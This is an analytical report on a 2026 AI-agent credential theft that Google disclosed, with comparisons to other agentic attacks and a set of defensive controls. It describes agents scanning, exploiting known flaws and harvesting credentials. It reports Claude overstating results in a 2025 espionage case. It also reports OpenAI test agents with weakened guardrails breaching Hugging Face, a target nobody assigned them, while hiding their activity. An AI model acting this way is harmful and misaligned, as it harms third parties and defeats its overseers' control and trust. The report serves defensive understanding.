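The table divides the campaign into tasks. "Reported" marks statements from Google or from press coverage of its September report. "Inferred" marks unconfirmed conclusions that fit the reported facts.

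| Task | Done by | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the aim | A person | Inferred |
| Breaking into the cloud environment | Probably a person, perhaps with AI help | Inferred |
| Writing the prompt | Probably a person | Inferred |
| Writing the instruction files | Unknown | Unknown |
| Planning the campaign | A person and the chatbot | Reported, but not how they split it |
| Coding the pipeline | Mostly the chatbot | Inferred |
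| Scanning for vulnerable systems | Agents | Reported |
| Exploiting the flaws | Probably agents | Inferred |
| Fixing errors | Agents | Reported |
| Changing IP addresses | Agents | Reported |
| Collecting credentials | Agents | Reported |
| Using or selling credentials | Unknown | Unknown |

Google suspects the attacker wanted money, and no account suggests the chatbot came up with the idea of stealing logins. It is less clear who chose the systems to attack. The prompt or the files may have named a kind of target, or the agents may have scanned whatever they could reach.

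Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* also supports the view that the break-in came before the agents' work. It reports that the group planned, built and executed the campaign "in less than six hours after" the compromise. Taken literally, this means the six hours began at the break-in, so the attacker could not have waited inside the cloud for days before starting.

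Planning and coding are the hardest tasks to divide between the person and the chatbot. If the instruction files listed the stages of the theft, most of the plan already existed and the chatbot only adapted it to the victim's cloud. If they contained general advice, the chatbot had to work out the stages itself. It may have written most of the software, or it may have installed existing tools and written a few lines to connect them.

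The agents appear in more rows than the person does, but the number of rows is a poor measure of their share of the work. Splitting "scanning" into five smaller tasks would give the agents more rows without changing what happened.

### Did anyone approve each step?

Riley and The Hacker News both call the attacker's framework "autonomous". eSecurity Planet, writing about the same Google report, describes agents that coordinate parts of an attack "under human direction". Both descriptions can be correct because people use "autonomous" in at least three ways. It can mean that nobody approves each step, that nobody is present during the run, or that nobody supplies the aim or the expertise.

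The six-hour campaign very likely ran without a person approving each step. Many coding chatbots ask for approval before running a command that could cause damage, but users can often turn these requests off. An attacker who left them on would have had to answer them for hours, which is hard to reconcile with ITPro's report that the AI fixed problems without manual intervention. CyberInsider also describes a general shift towards agents that decide how to carry out tasks set by somebody else.

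An ordinary backup program also copies thousands of files without anyone approving each one. The lack of approval is more notable in this attack because the agents were choosing how to respond to errors, so the attacker had accepted actions that nobody had specified in advance.

### Was anyone present during the run?

No account states that the attacker left the agents alone. Riley's statement that troubleshooting and IP rotation ran "without an operator" comes closest, but it covers only those two tasks. The campaign was also shorter than a working day, so one person could have watched all of it.

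An attacker who watches without typing leaves almost no trace. Cloud logs record the programs that ran and the connections they made, and these would look the same whether or not the attacker was reading the output. Investigators could also have trouble telling a command the attacker typed from one the chatbot issued, unless they had a record of the conversation.

The difference affects how many attacks one person can run. Someone who has to stay nearby in case the agents get stuck can run only as many campaigns as they can watch. If the agents can safely be left alone, that person could start several campaigns in one evening and collect the results in the morning. Google's evidence shows that the agents needed little help this time, but not that the attacker could have relied on that.

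### Who supplied the aim and the expertise?

The attacker, not the chatbot, set the campaign's goal of obtaining credentials and gave the chatbot a prompt to pursue it.

The expertise probably came from the methods somebody had prepared in the instruction files and from the model's training, which covered a good deal of programming and computer networking. A short prompt could draw on both, so ITPro's description of the prompt as "simple" is weak evidence of how much skill the campaign required.

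Whether the expertise came mostly from the files or from the model affects who could repeat the theft. If it came mostly from the files, an attacker without them would struggle, at least until they began to circulate. Many people with access to a similar chatbot could attempt the same theft if the model supplied most of the expertise. Giving the same model the same prompt in a test network, with and without the files, could show how much each contributed, but nobody has published such an experiment.

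Matthews reports Google's warning that AI could make attacks easier for criminals with limited technical skill. The six-hour campaign would be good evidence for this if the attacker was a novice. But an expert who wrote the files and used agents to save time would have left a similar record.

### Why did Google say "first" only in November?

Google's public position changed over about seven months. *Google flags urgency as AI reshapes cyber threats* (Mitchell, 2026) reported on 28 April that fully agentic, mass-scale attacks had not yet been widely observed, according to Sandra Joyce, who leads Google's threat intelligence work. The six-hour campaign took place in the same quarter, possibly after Joyce spoke. Google disclosed it in September, but the research presented the general trend as "an incremental shift", in Mitchell's words. In November Google announced that attackers had, for the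 first time, managed to "fully automate vulnerability discovery and exploitation without a human in the loop" (quoted by Otto). A human in the loop is a person who directs or approves steps while an operation is running.

The November claim depends on the difference between discovering a flaw and finding computers that have it. The agents in the six-hour campaign scanned for vulnerable systems, but they seem to have looked for flaws that were already known. Nothing in the coverage suggests that they discovered a new one.

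The system in the November report, exploit_agent, went further. It examined software updates to work out what they had fixed, then wrote and launched its own attacks. It automated both discovery and exploitation, so Google could call this a first without contradicting its description of the earlier theft as autonomous.

But the November finding does not fully close the gap Google described in September if the caveat concerned only zero-days, as CyberInsider and Mitchell worded it. exploit_agent attacks flaws that already have patches, so they are not zero-days. Riley's broader wording, which covered fully autonomous attacks of any kind, fits the November announcement better.

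Otto's opening sentence also goes beyond Google's quoted words, which cover only discovery and exploitation. It describes an attack run "end-to-end" by AI, without human involvement at any stage of the intrusion. A person still had to set up exploit_agent and give it access to AI models, and the apparent concentration on French media and education sites suggests that someone chose the targets.

Other organisations have also announced firsts. *The Agentic AI threat cluster*, by the security company Tenable, lists seven confirmed incidents between November 2025 and August 2026 in which "autonomous or semi-autonomous" AI systems carried out attacks or escaped containment. Tenable calls one of the attackers, JADEPUFFER, "the first documented agentic threat actor". JADEPUFFER broke in through a platform for building AI workflows, then extorted money over a database. Tenable's claim doesn't conflict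 with Google's, because an attacker can use agents without automating the discovery of flaws.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) describes the best-known earlier case. Anthropic linked the group responsible, which it labelled GTG-1002, to the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to attack about thirty organisations and succeeded against a few.

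The operators connected Claude to hacking tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of linking language models to other software. Claude then broke the attack into smaller technical tasks and gave them to sub-agents, which were further copies of Claude. One might scan for vulnerabilities while another checked whether stolen credentials worked. Others extracted data or moved from one machine in a network to the next. In the final phase, the system documented its work for a handoff.

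Anthropic estimated that AI carried out 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. People selected the targets and approved a few major steps, such as moving from scouting a network to attacking it and choosing which data to take, but they did not approve each smaller step.

The percentage can understate the person's role. A model can send thousands of requests in the time a person takes to make one decision, so it will account for most of the actions in almost any count. Yet many of those actions would never have happened if the person had not decided to proceed. Google has given no percentage for the six-hour campaign, and a similar figure would have the same weakness.

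No account of the six-hour campaign mentions comparable approval points. That could mean that agents had improved since 2025, but the credential theft may also have called for fewer decisions. Spies who have chosen thirty organisations need to decide which documents matter and how much risk of discovery to accept, while a thief collecting logins in bulk can take everything and sort it later.

Anthropic also found that Claude sometimes overstated its results, for instance by claiming to have obtained credentials that did not work. Mandiant's figure of "thousands" in the six-hour case would therefore be much more reliable if it came from counting the stolen credentials than if it came from the agents' own summary.

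### The Hugging Face breach

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a website where developers share AI models and data, with no criminal involved. According to PBS's *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans*, the agents had a test to solve and concluded that Hugging Face would have the solution.

Two OpenAI models powered the system, one already available to the public and a more capable one that the company used internally. For the test, OpenAI had reduced the guardrails that normally restricted what the models would do in cybersecurity tasks.

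Accounts differ on how many agents took part. Otto refers to a single OpenAI agent, while Sify reports that as many as 700 coordinated the attack, tried to communicate through an improvised message board and hid their activities. Sify attributes the finding to METR and Redwood Research, which study the risks of advanced AI. One system can run many copies of an agent, which may explain some of the difference.

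This breach went further than the credential theft in one respect, because the agents picked a target that nobody had given them. Their aim still came from people at OpenAI, who set the test, connected the models to tools and weakened the guardrails, but did not intend the means the agents used.

There is also better evidence that nobody was closely supervising the Hugging Face attack. PBS reports that Hugging Face took days to detect it, and that OpenAI took longer still to realise its own agents were responsible. Anyone at OpenAI who had been following the agents' actions should have known much sooner. In the six-hour campaign, only the unidentified attacker could say whether anyone was watching.

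The comparison also shows why a lack of human involvement is a poor measure of danger to the public. The attacker in the six-hour campaign wanted the credentials and may have had a plan for using them, while OpenAI's agents were trying to get the answer to a test. But a company can't rely on criminals' motives to predict where the next breach will come from.

### Could ordinary scripts have done the same?

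Software broke into computers unattended long before language models existed. In 1988 a student released the Morris worm, which copied itself between computers by exploiting known weaknesses and guessing passwords. Nobody approved its steps, and its author could not control it once it had spread. In both respects it was at least as autonomous as the six-hour campaign.

A skilled programmer could probably have written scripts to scan for known flaws, exploit them, copy the credentials and change IP addresses. None of these tasks requires a language model. GTIG did not consider the techniques new, and Matthews quotes Hultquist as saying in November that attackers were mostly "still going after known, unfixed issues".

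The agents' main contribution was probably flexibility. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, built a test system called Zealot in which a supervising agent receives the overall objective and chooses each specialist agent as it goes, instead of following a fixed workflow. If one approach fails, such a system can try another that nobody listed beforehand. Google has not disclosed whether the agents in the six-hour campaign had such a supervisor.

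Flexibility is most useful when the attacker doesn't know what to expect. In a familiar environment with few errors, it would save little time, and a script would be cheaper and more predictable.

The agents also built the pipeline during the six hours, whereas a script has to be written before the attack starts. But the instruction files were prepared beforehand too, so a fair comparison would give the script's author as much preparation time as the files took. With that time, a good programmer might have matched the result, so the campaign's speed can't be credited entirely to AI.

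### How strong is Google's evidence?

A sceptic could accept that the theft happened but doubt that AI played as large a role as Google says. They might suspect that the attacker used a chatbot to write some scripts, ran ordinary hacking tools and occasionally asked for help with an error. Google, which sells protection against AI attacks, could call this an "autonomous multi-agent framework" without saying anything strictly false. To test the claim, outsiders would need the prompt, the files and the name of the model, none of which Google has published.

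Google has a commercial interest in how this question is answered. *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026), its announcement accompanying the November report, also promotes Google AI Threat Defense, a product that uses Gemini to defend against such attacks. The more independent the attackers' software seems, the stronger the case for buying automated defences.

Anthropic's 2025 report drew similar criticism. Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, told Ars Technica he did not believe attackers could get the models to cooperate so much more than everyone else can. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont said the attackers weren't inventing anything new, and objected that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let other companies look for the same intruder. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of using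 dubious studies to frighten people into regulating open models.

These objections apply only partly to Google's account. Tentler questioned how well the models performed, but models improved considerably between the autumn of 2025 and the spring of 2026. Google concedes Beaumont's point about novelty. LeCun's charge was about motive, but a company with a motive to exaggerate may still be right. The most serious objection is the lack of published technical evidence, and it applies to Google's account almost unchanged.

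The best reply is that Mandiant had direct access to the intrusion. Its investigators could examine the machines that ran the framework, and they would have had little reason to describe a prompt and Markdown playbooks unless they had recovered at least part of them or a record of them. Programs, files and timestamps could also show that the pipeline was built within hours and that new versions followed soon after errors, a pace that a person typing by hand would have struggled to sustain.

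In the GTG-1002 case, Anthropic owned the model, so it could read what the operators asked Claude to do, but it could see less directly what happened on the victims' machines. In the credential theft, Mandiant was better able than Anthropic had been to establish what the attacker's software did, but less able to establish what the attacker had asked for. If the chatbot was Gemini, Google may have been able to combine both kinds of evidence, but it has not said so.

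Unit 42 published more detailed evidence from another case. Its researchers recovered a session from 7 May 2026 in which an agent running a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek identified a known flaw and tried to exploit it. They set out the sequence of actions and wrote that they "were unable to recover additional operator input beyond the initial task", so the operator may have typed something else that they didn't find. Press accounts of Google's description of the six-hour campaign don't make clear whether Mandiant had a complete session or only parts of one.

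In September, Google told readers that it had not seen attackers reach full autonomy, even though it had a fast, large theft to report and was willing to call the framework autonomous. This restraint makes its account more credible, because a company concerned only with alarming its customers would have had little reason to add that caveat. The evidence is therefore good enough to accept that agents ran most of the scanning and harvesting, and fairly good that they fixed errors themselves. Establishing that no person intervened at any point would require a complete record of the session.

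## How unusual is a six-hour attack?

In 2003 the Slammer worm, which found victims by contacting random addresses, infected tens of thousands of machines within about ten minutes, so six hours is not a record for an automated attack. The six-hour campaign is more unusual in that the time included planning and building the attack, which attackers normally finish before anyone could start timing them.

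### What the six hours measure

The six hours cover planning, building and running the campaign, according to ITPro, but probably not the break-in.

Most of the statistics that security companies publish on attack speed cover one intruder inside one organisation, and exclude the time the attacker spent writing software beforehand. Mandiant's latest annual report, *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), covers break-ins the company investigated between January and December 2025, so all of its data predates the six-hour campaign.

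| Measure | Starts when | Ends when | Mandiant's figure for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout time | An intruder enters a network | The intruder reaches a second machine there | None in its summary |
| Hand-off time | One criminal group breaks in | A second group has access | 22 seconds (median) |
| Dwell time | An intruder enters a network | Someone detects the intrusion | 14 days (median) |
| Time to exploit | The vendor releases a patch | Attackers first exploit the flaw | −7 days (mean) |

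Defenders care about breakout time because they can contain an intrusion much more easily while it affects only one machine. The hand-off figure is narrower because it covers only attacks in which criminals who specialise in breaking in pass their access to a second group, which steals data or locks the victim's files for ransom. The median hand-off took more than eight hours in 2022. It fell to 22 seconds because the first group now often installs the second group's software during the initial infection. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* adds that only 9% of the 2025 investigations involved a hand-off, so the 22-second figure is a poor guide to attacks in general.

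*M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reported that median dwell time rose from 11 days in 2024 to 14 days in 2025, which is 56 times as long as a six-hour campaign. But that figure covers very different kinds of intruder, and the median was 122 days for cases of espionage and of North Korean IT workers who had infiltrated companies. A scan that sends out huge numbers of connections is easier to notice than a spy who reads a few documents a week. Even so, fast detection is far from guaranteed, since Hugging Face took days to notice the OpenAI agents in its systems.

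The mean time to exploit is negative because attackers exploited some flaws before a patch existed. A few very early cases can pull the mean below zero even if attackers exploit many flaws only after the patch. The figure measures the time to the first known attack on a flaw anywhere in the world. The agents in the six-hour campaign probably used flaws that were already public, so the time that owners of vulnerable systems took to install the patches is more relevant.

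None of these figures can show whether the campaign was faster or slower than a typical attack. A thief could plan, build and run a bulk theft in six hours and still go undetected for a month.

### The 69-minute database theft

A case that the security company Sysdig recorded on 10 May 2026, in the same quarter as the credential theft, shows more clearly how quickly an agent can work inside a network. According to Clark (2026) in *AI agent at the wheel*, the attacker entered through a known flaw in marimo, a tool for writing and running data-analysis code in a web browser. The attacker copied two cloud credentials from the machine running marimo and used them to fetch a login key from the cloud service where the victim stored its secrets. The key gave access to a gateway server, from which the agent copied an internal database in less than two minutes.

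The post says the whole attack took under an hour, but its own timeline runs almost 69 minutes, from 18:23:44 to 19:32:23. The breakout time was roughly 67 minutes, counting to the attacker's first login to the gateway server.

Most of that time was a pause. According to the timeline, the attacker first used the stolen cloud credentials 48 minutes after leaving the first machine, which leaves about 21 minutes of recorded activity. Clark suggests that the attacker was moving the credentials from one set of tools to another, although that passage gives the gap as four minutes. If a person had to make the transfer, the slowest part of the attack may have been manual.

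Sysdig had the commands, so Clark could give detailed evidence for an agent. One block of commands began with a note in Chinese that meant "See what else we can do." The attacker also requested a database table without having seen any sign that it existed, apparently guessing its name from those that similar programs use. Clark argues that a script written in advance would have contained neither the note nor the guess. The evidence applies to the stages after the break-in. The post doesn't say whether the systems belonged to a real company or were decoys that researchers had set up to attract attackers.

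The 69 minutes cover the time from entry to theft at one victim and exclude any preparation. Google has published no equivalent figure for the six-hour campaign, whose agents may have spent only seconds on each vulnerable server, so the two cases can't be ranked by speed. Both attackers spread their traffic over many addresses. The Sysdig attacker sent 12 requests through 11 addresses in 22 seconds.

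### The 647,017 systems in Unit 42's report

Unit 42 published a report on 30 July about a session it recovered from a DeepSeek agent, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits*. The agent was looking for a flaw worth attacking and chose one in n8n, a program that businesses use to automate routine tasks. It found 647,017 copies of n8n on the internet.

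The agent did not contact 647,017 systems. It got the number from FOFA, a search engine that keeps an index of devices connected to the internet, much as Google keeps an index of web pages. A person could have looked up the same total in a few moments. Unit 42 describes how the agent then narrowed the search:

| Stage | Number of systems |
|---|---|
| Copies of n8n in the FOFA index | 647,017 |
| Copies in China | 25,209 |
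| Addresses the agent sampled | About 100 |
| Addresses it probed | About 40 |
| Vulnerable versions it found | 3 |
| Successful break-ins | 0 |

The attack needed a web form that accepted file uploads without a login, and the agent found only forms that required one. The agent then scanned more than 50 other Chinese systems and found no usable forms. An earlier attempt against a different program had also failed. The same attacker stole data from three organisations and ran commands on 11 other systems using conventional tools, without the agent's help.

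Unit 42 estimates that the agent did "hundreds of hours of manual targeting analysis in mere minutes", but doesn't show how it reached that figure. It seems high for the probing alone, since a person who spent ten minutes on each of 40 addresses would finish in under seven hours. The estimate may also include the agent's research into which flaw to attack, in which it compared ten families of software and searched for published attack code. That work takes judgement, and an agent that does it in minutes saves its operator a lot of time even when the attack fails.

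The size of a search is a poor measure of an attack's success. The six-hour campaign differs from this case because its agents stole thousands of credentials.

### How much would early detection have saved?

"Thousands" implies at least 2,000 credentials. Over six hours, anyone trying to stop the theft would have faced the loss of about 333 credentials an hour, or one every 11 seconds. The true average was at least that high, because the total may have been larger and the campaign took less than six hours.

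The first column of figures below assumes the agents stole credentials at a steady rate throughout. This is only for illustration, because they can't have stolen anything until at least part of the pipeline worked. The second column assumes they spent two hours building it and then collected 500 credentials an hour for four hours.

| Someone stops the campaign after | Stolen at a steady rate | Stolen if building took two hours |
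|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 333 | 0 |
| 3 hours | 1,000 | 500 |
| 6 hours | 2,000 | 2,000 |

If the credentials were stolen at a steady rate over six hours, a response after one hour would have prevented five sixths of the theft, and a response after three hours would have prevented half. If the first two hours were spent building and the theft began only then, a response within the first hour would have prevented all of it. A later start makes early detection more valuable, but once the theft begins, each hour of delay lets the attacker take a larger share.

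An alarm also doesn't stop the theft until someone acts on it. If it goes off after one hour but nobody reads it until the next morning, it prevents none of the loss. If an analyst needs another two hours to investigate and shut down the programs, the loss is the one shown in the three-hour row.

Who notices the attack also matters. The organisation that owned the cloud environment could have ended the campaign by cutting off the attacker's programs, but the owner of a single scanned server could only have protected that server, unless its complaint reached someone who could act on the whole environment in time. In 2025, organisations first learned of an intrusion from their own monitoring in 52% of Mandiant's cases, from an outside party in 34%, and from the attackers in 14%. An outside warning is likely to be slow, since someone has to trace the traffic and find the right person to contact.

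Stopping the campaign would not have cancelled the credentials already stolen, which was a separate job for their owners or an automatic system.

### Could AI models work this fast?

The best public evidence comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models. AISI builds simulated networks, called cyber ranges, and measures how far a model can get through an attack on its own. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company network and requires 32 steps in sequence. AISI says real attacks of this type take human experts many hours, days or weeks.

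The results that the AI Security Institute published in May 2026 are the most relevant because they date from the same quarter as the theft. An updated version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in 3 of 10. Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete a second range, Cooling Tower, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

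These ranges are harder in one respect than the six-hour campaign. An attacker working through a single network has to complete every step, so one failure can end the attempt, whereas a thief collecting credentials in bulk can skip any system that causes trouble. If some models could complete a 32-step attack by then, an agent with prepared instructions could plausibly scan for known flaws and copy credentials.

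This doesn't identify the model used in the six-hour campaign. That model may have been much weaker than Mythos Preview, and it may have been an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. The AI Security Institute found that open-weight models trailed the best models by 6 to 10 months in its 2025 tests and that the gap had since narrowed. It added that these findings did not predict whether open models would match the more recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

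AISI's newest results, from 1 December 2026, are for a tougher range called Zero Energy. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The designers of earlier ranges had planted a weak route for the model to find, but Zero Energy had none, so the models had to discover their own way through.

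OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 that it completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50. The median run took much longer and cost more, at 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

It is a coincidence that the fastest run lasted almost as long as the credential theft. A Zero Energy run measures how long a model takes to get through one well-built network, while the six-hour campaign collected logins from what were probably many poorly maintained systems. GPT-6.2 Astra also came out in November, months after the theft. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) criticises some coverage for another mismatched comparison, between the five-hour run and the five months people had spent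 building the range, which is a different task from getting through it.

### Would the same speed work against a defended network?

AISI's results are a limited guide to attacks on networks with active defenders. The ranges it used in the spring had no security staff or defensive software, and models were not penalized for setting off alarms. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* quotes the researchers' warning that no single benchmark result is "a precise measure of AI capability".

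Zero Energy was more realistic, with automated security controls and a design that followed many standard defensive practices. But Thesis9 explains that nobody was watching the network or responding to the attack. The test therefore can't show how likely a real security team would be to notice and disconnect the intruder during a run, which took a median of 15.4 hours.

A mistake in the setup also gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI intended. They had no login details but began roughly where an attacker would be after gaining a foothold. OpenAI's usual restrictions on hacking were also switched off, so the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) cautions that the results don't reflect how the models perform in public use.

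Other features of the test could have made it harder or easier than a real attack. Zero Energy was smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users, which left fewer ways in but also less to search. The models had no internet access, so they couldn't download tools, whereas an agent in a hijacked cloud environment probably could. AISI describes the results as "a floor, not a ceiling" because the models may be capable of more than the test required.

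The six-hour campaign had little need to beat a well-defended network, because its agents could skip systems that resisted and collect from the rest. Whoever was monitoring the cloud environment either missed the activity or responded too late to prevent the theft of thousands of credentials. The case is therefore good evidence that agents can work quickly against poorly defended targets, but much weaker evidence that they can do so against well-defended ones.

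### Is speed the main advantage?

GTIG's John Hultquist told The Hacker News that he thinks criminals will favour attacks that are over before defenders can respond. A slower thief may lose access halfway through. In November he said that attackers were working "with much greater speed and scale", Matthews reported.

Mandiant's figures for 2025 give his prediction some support. According to Kutscher, criminals aimed for immediate impact while spies tried to stay hidden as long as possible. Spies who want to read a government's correspondence for a year gain little from speed, so the prediction makes most sense for criminals like the six-hour attacker, who probably wanted money.

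The other view is that mass scanning was already fast and that AI mainly reduces preparation. Clark makes a similar argument about the Sysdig case, pointing out that sophisticated scripts are also quick and can do many things at once. The change, in Clark's words, is "one of cost, not capability". An attacker who relies on scripts has to pay a programmer whenever the target changes, while one who uses an agent pays mainly to run the model.

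Suppose a programmer needs 40 hours to write attack scripts that take one hour to run. An agent that writes the same scripts in five hours and runs them in one cuts the total from 41 hours to six, but the owners of the vulnerable systems still have only one hour to react. If the attacker reuses the scripts the next day, the attack takes one hour either way.

Criminals cut the median hand-off time from eight hours to 22 seconds by installing software in advance. Mandiant attributes the change to closer cooperation between groups. It also wrote that it did not consider 2025 the year when breaches were "the direct result of AI".

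The second view fits the six-hour campaign better. Six hours is slow for software that only scans and copies, but very fast for an operation that also includes planning and programming. Easier preparation is still a problem for defenders because it lets more attackers run more campaigns, even if no single campaign gets faster.

Hultquist could also be right about this case, depending on how the agents divided their time. If they spent five of the six hours building the pipeline, they stole at least 2,000 credentials in the last hour, and the owners had almost no time to respond. If they had the pipeline working within 30 minutes, the theft lasted most of a working day, and an alert security team would have had a reasonable chance of interrupting it.

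## What would have stopped it or limited the damage?

Ordinary precautions would probably have prevented much of the theft, because the agents relied on known techniques. The organisation that owned the cloud environment could have done the most to limit it, while the owners of the stolen credentials could only have made their own systems harder to break into and their keys less useful to a thief.

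How the attacker got in and which flaws were exploited are unknown, so outsiders can't tell which precautions were missing. The table lists a control for each stage of the attack and the people who could have applied it.

| Stage | Control | Who could have applied it |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking into the cloud | Stronger logins | The first victim |
| Setting up the agents | Fewer permissions for each account | The first victim |
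| Scanning other systems | Limits on outgoing traffic | The first victim |
| Exploiting flaws | Patching, and removing exposed systems | Owners of the credentials |
| Using the stolen credentials | Short-lived keys and automatic cancellation | Owners, and the services that issue the keys |
| Running the model | Refusals, monitoring and account closures | AI developers |

### Protecting the cloud account

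Most cloud break-ins involve somebody's login. Identity compromise underpinned 83% of the compromises Google Cloud reported on for the second half of 2025. Recorded Future (2026), a threat intelligence company, found valid accounts and misused credentials in every case it examined where attackers got beyond the edge of a cloud environment.

Multifactor authentication (MFA) requires proof of identity beyond the password, such as a code from a phone. It stops a thief who has only the password, but a fake login page can collect the code too and pass both to the real site within seconds. Phishing-resistant MFA uses a passkey or hardware device that works only at the real site's address, so the fake page gets nothing it can use.

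MFA would not have helped if the attacker entered with a stolen access key or login token. Programs use access keys to log in without a person's approval, and a website issues a login token only after the MFA check, so whoever steals the token skips the check. MFA also would not have stopped an attacker who exploited a flaw in an application running in the cloud, which Google Cloud saw attackers do increasingly often in late 2025.

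Password resets can also let attackers get around MFA. In a break-in that Microsoft (2026) investigated, the attacker took over accounts by deceiving people and abusing the self-service password reset system. Mandiant, in advice published by Google Cloud, recommends that staff verify every reset request by hand when the threat is high, for example on a live video call. It recommends this only for limited periods because it slows down employees who have forgotten a password.

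### Limiting what one account can do

An organisation can also limit what an intruder can do after getting in. Under the principle of least privilege, each account has only the permissions it needs. For example, an account that a website uses to fetch product photos from storage does not need permission to start new machines or create access keys. An intruder who stole that account's key could look at the photos but could not set up a team of agents. Cloud customers can also cap the number of machines an account may start, or block the most powerful types.

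In the case that Microsoft investigated, the attacker tried to add new credentials to an identity that a program used, but lacked the necessary permissions. Those credentials would have given the attacker a way in even after the organisation locked the stolen user accounts. The attacker still continued exploring the environment and took over three more user accounts.

Administrators need broad permissions to start machines and change settings. If the attacker stole an administrator's login, least privilege would have done little unless the organisation also required a second person to approve unusual changes. The attacker also may not have needed to start a new machine, because scanning takes little computing power and one existing server with an internet connection could have been enough.

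Organisations can also divide their networks into separate segments, so that an intruder in one can't easily reach the others. In the six-hour campaign, this could have protected the first victim's data. It would not have protected strangers elsewhere on the internet, whose systems the agents reached from outside.

### Watching outgoing traffic

Many organisations inspect incoming traffic much more carefully than outgoing traffic. Yet most servers contact only a few places. A shop's web server may need to reach its database, a payment company and a site that supplies software updates. If the shop allowed only these destinations, a scan launched from that server would fail at the first connection.

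A less strict option is to allow the traffic but raise an alarm when it looks odd. *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), from the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, advises organisations to look for sudden bursts of activity and for outgoing traffic that differs from a system's normal behaviour. A server that usually connects to three other machines and suddenly contacts thousands would show both signs.

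The owner of the hijacked cloud environment was in the best position to notice the scan. Rotating IP addresses disguised it from the targets, but if all the addresses belonged to that environment, the owner could have seen every connection in a single set of records. The frequent address changes would also have been unusual.

A list of permitted destinations might also have cut the agents off from the model that directed them. This would not have worked if the model ran inside the hijacked environment, or if the organisation's own programmers used the same AI service, because the service would then have been on the list.

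Strict lists are hard to maintain for systems that must contact many sites, such as a search engine or a program that checks web links. An intruder with enough permissions can also change the list, so the people who control it should not be the ones who run the servers.

### What the owners of the credentials could do

The agents looked for vulnerable systems, so the owners' best defence was to keep any such systems out of their reach. Patching does this, but owners often have only days to do it. Google Cloud describes attackers exploiting React2Shell, a flaw in a popular programming framework, within days of its disclosure. Otto reports that hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days of the release of two fixes for PHP, a language used to build websites, on 21 October. Most of them didn't work and were probably AI-generated, but one working exploit is enough for an attacker.

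The six-hour campaign probably relied on older flaws, in which case prompt patching would have protected many of the owners. Patching after the theft would not have cancelled any keys or passwords the agents had already copied. Patching also can't stop zero-day attacks, which are increasing. Google counted 22 exploited zero-days in August 2026, according to Otto, compared with a monthly average of eight in 2025.

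Google Cloud's hardening advice starts with organisations identifying which of their applications and services outsiders can reach, because they can't patch systems they have forgotten. Forgotten systems matter more now. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) says the ARTEX attack software excels at finding neglected systems, such as supplier portals, old services and applications for employees.

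Zorz (2026), in *ARTEX, Cairn and friends*, describes a more radical response from Florian Roth, head of research at the security company Nextron Systems. Roth argues that skilled attackers used to be scarce and spent their time on valuable targets, so smaller organisations faced only crude automated scans. Agents can examine even an obscure organisation closely with little effort, searching its old web pages and the full history of its code for a leaked password. Roth proposes "defensive minimalism", which means removing everything that people don't need to do their jobs.

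Switching off old servers would work well against the six-hour campaign, since a thief who collects credentials in bulk can't take them from a server that is no longer online. But this can be difficult, because someone must first find out whether a ten-year-old ordering system, for example, still has users, and a small company may have nobody who knows.

Owners can also limit what an attacker gains from a break-in. A server whose only key can read a single database exposes much less than one with the administrator's password in a settings file. Keeping secrets in a separate, protected store also helps, although the attacker in the 69-minute database theft used stolen cloud credentials to fetch a key from such a store.

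### A key that lasts an hour

Many programs use a fixed access key that a programmer created once and saved in a file. The key may stay valid for a year or never expire. With short-lived keys, the program requests a temporary key from the cloud platform, which checks the machine's identity and issues one that expires soon. The program automatically requests a new key before the old one expires, and the file no longer contains a permanent secret.

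Suppose the agents copy two keys from a server at 10:20. The first expires at 11:00, an hour after the platform issued it, and the second is valid for a year. The thief sells both that evening, and the buyer tries them the next morning. The first key no longer works, but the second gives the buyer access for months unless somebody notices and cancels it.

The effect on a bulk theft is just as large. The table shows a hypothetical theft in which agents copy 2,000 keys at a steady rate over six hours, each at a random point in its lifetime.

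| Time | One-hour keys still working | One-year keys still working |
|---|---|---|
| End of the six hours | About 167 | About 1,999 |
| One hour later | 0 | About 1,999 |
| 30 days later | 0 | About 1,835 |

The agents copy about 333 one-hour keys during the final hour, and half of those expire before it ends. The one-year keys expire at a rate of five to six a day. A thief can take weeks to sort and sell one-year keys but has to use one-hour keys almost as soon as they arrive.

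AI agents can use a temporary key before it expires. The FBI describes ARTEX checking in less than a second what stolen cloud credentials allow. An attacker could then use the key to create a permanent account and keep access after the key expires. For this reason, *Detecting and Responding to Short‑Lived Cloud Session Token Exposure in Multi‑Cloud Environments*, a blog post by the security firm CyberReplay, warns against treating short-lived credentials as low-risk. Attackers who keep control of the server can also get around the time limit by requesting a new key every hour, as the legitimate program does.

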